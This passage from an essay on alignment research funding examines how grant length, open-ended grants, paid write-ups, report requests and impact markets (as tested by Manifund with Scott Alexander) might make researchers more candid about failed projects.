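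All these studies assume researchers who publish in journals, are cited and usually have a salary. An alignment researcher who posts on a forum gets karma and comments instead, which may count for little elsewhere. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed alignment as very fringe, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, so a reputation for honesty on LessWrong would not have helped many people get a university post.

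### What funders have tried

Longer grants would move a researcher from the second row of the table toward the first, because they would have time to recover from a failure before the next application and for their reputation to start to matter. But longer grants use up money quickly. The three-year PhD project among the LTFF's borderline examples would cost $175,000, about as much as four of the fund's average grants. A funder that commits this much to one person can take fewer chances on newcomers.

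Open-ended grants protect researchers in a different way, because they don't require researchers to promise a specific project that they might fail to deliver. Wentworth's $50,000 grant was open-ended, but it lasted only six months and went to someone with an unusually strong record. Bergal and colleagues also had to pass it to a private funder, because they feared that a charity might not be able to fund such general work. They planned to make similar grants through EA Funds later. One grant to a successful researcher can't show whether open-ended funding makes people more candid about failure.

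Paying for write-ups changes the inequality directly. In the invented example, $3,500 would be enough for the researcher with one month of savings to break even by being candid. Jonas Vollmer similarly suggested paying $2,000 for any well-received evaluation of a grant, though the evaluator would not necessarily be the grantee. Funders would have to pay only for clear reports of failure, or they would get more vague ones.

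A cheaper way for funders to get reports is to ask for them. *Understanding Trust*, an update on a funded project, says it was written mainly because the crowdfunding site Manifund had nudged its author. The LTFF required progress reports but kept them private. A public request makes a researcher's silence more noticeable, though it doesn't by itself make a frank answer safer.

The most elaborate trial has been of paying for work after it is done. In an "impact market", investors fund a project at the start in return for a share of any later prize. When the project ends, a larger funder judges what it was worth and pays that amount as the prize. If the project fails, the researcher keeps the investors' money and the investors take the loss. Christiano and Vitalik Buterin had proposed versions of the idea, and Manifund tested it with Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, in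 a round of small forecasting projects.

Vague reports do badly in this system because the judge finds nothing in them to pay for, and plain failures do no better. One judge, quoted on Astral Codex Ten, scored many projects at $0 because he tried to value results rather than effort. An investor who had lost money on a researcher's last project would presumably also hesitate to back the next.

The tests of impact markets were too small to be worth the trouble. Manifund's *What happened to impact markets* (2026) concludes that the markets "didn't pan out", mainly because few people are good at pricing unproven projects and coordinating everyone was expensive. Its author proposed a session on the subject at a conference where Christiano was a speaker, but nobody signed up. Manifund still thinks impact markets could work at a larger scale and now plans demonstrations with pretend money.

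A judge who values results could still pay for a well-documented failure. If it stopped two other people from spending six months on the same idea, it would be worth more than many LTFF grants. There may be some demand for such unglamorous work. In the discussion of Matolcsi's proposal, one reader said they would probably give at least $100,000 in a year to an organization that checked important safety papers, if its staff were competent. A researcher at such an organization would draw a salary whether or not the results held up.
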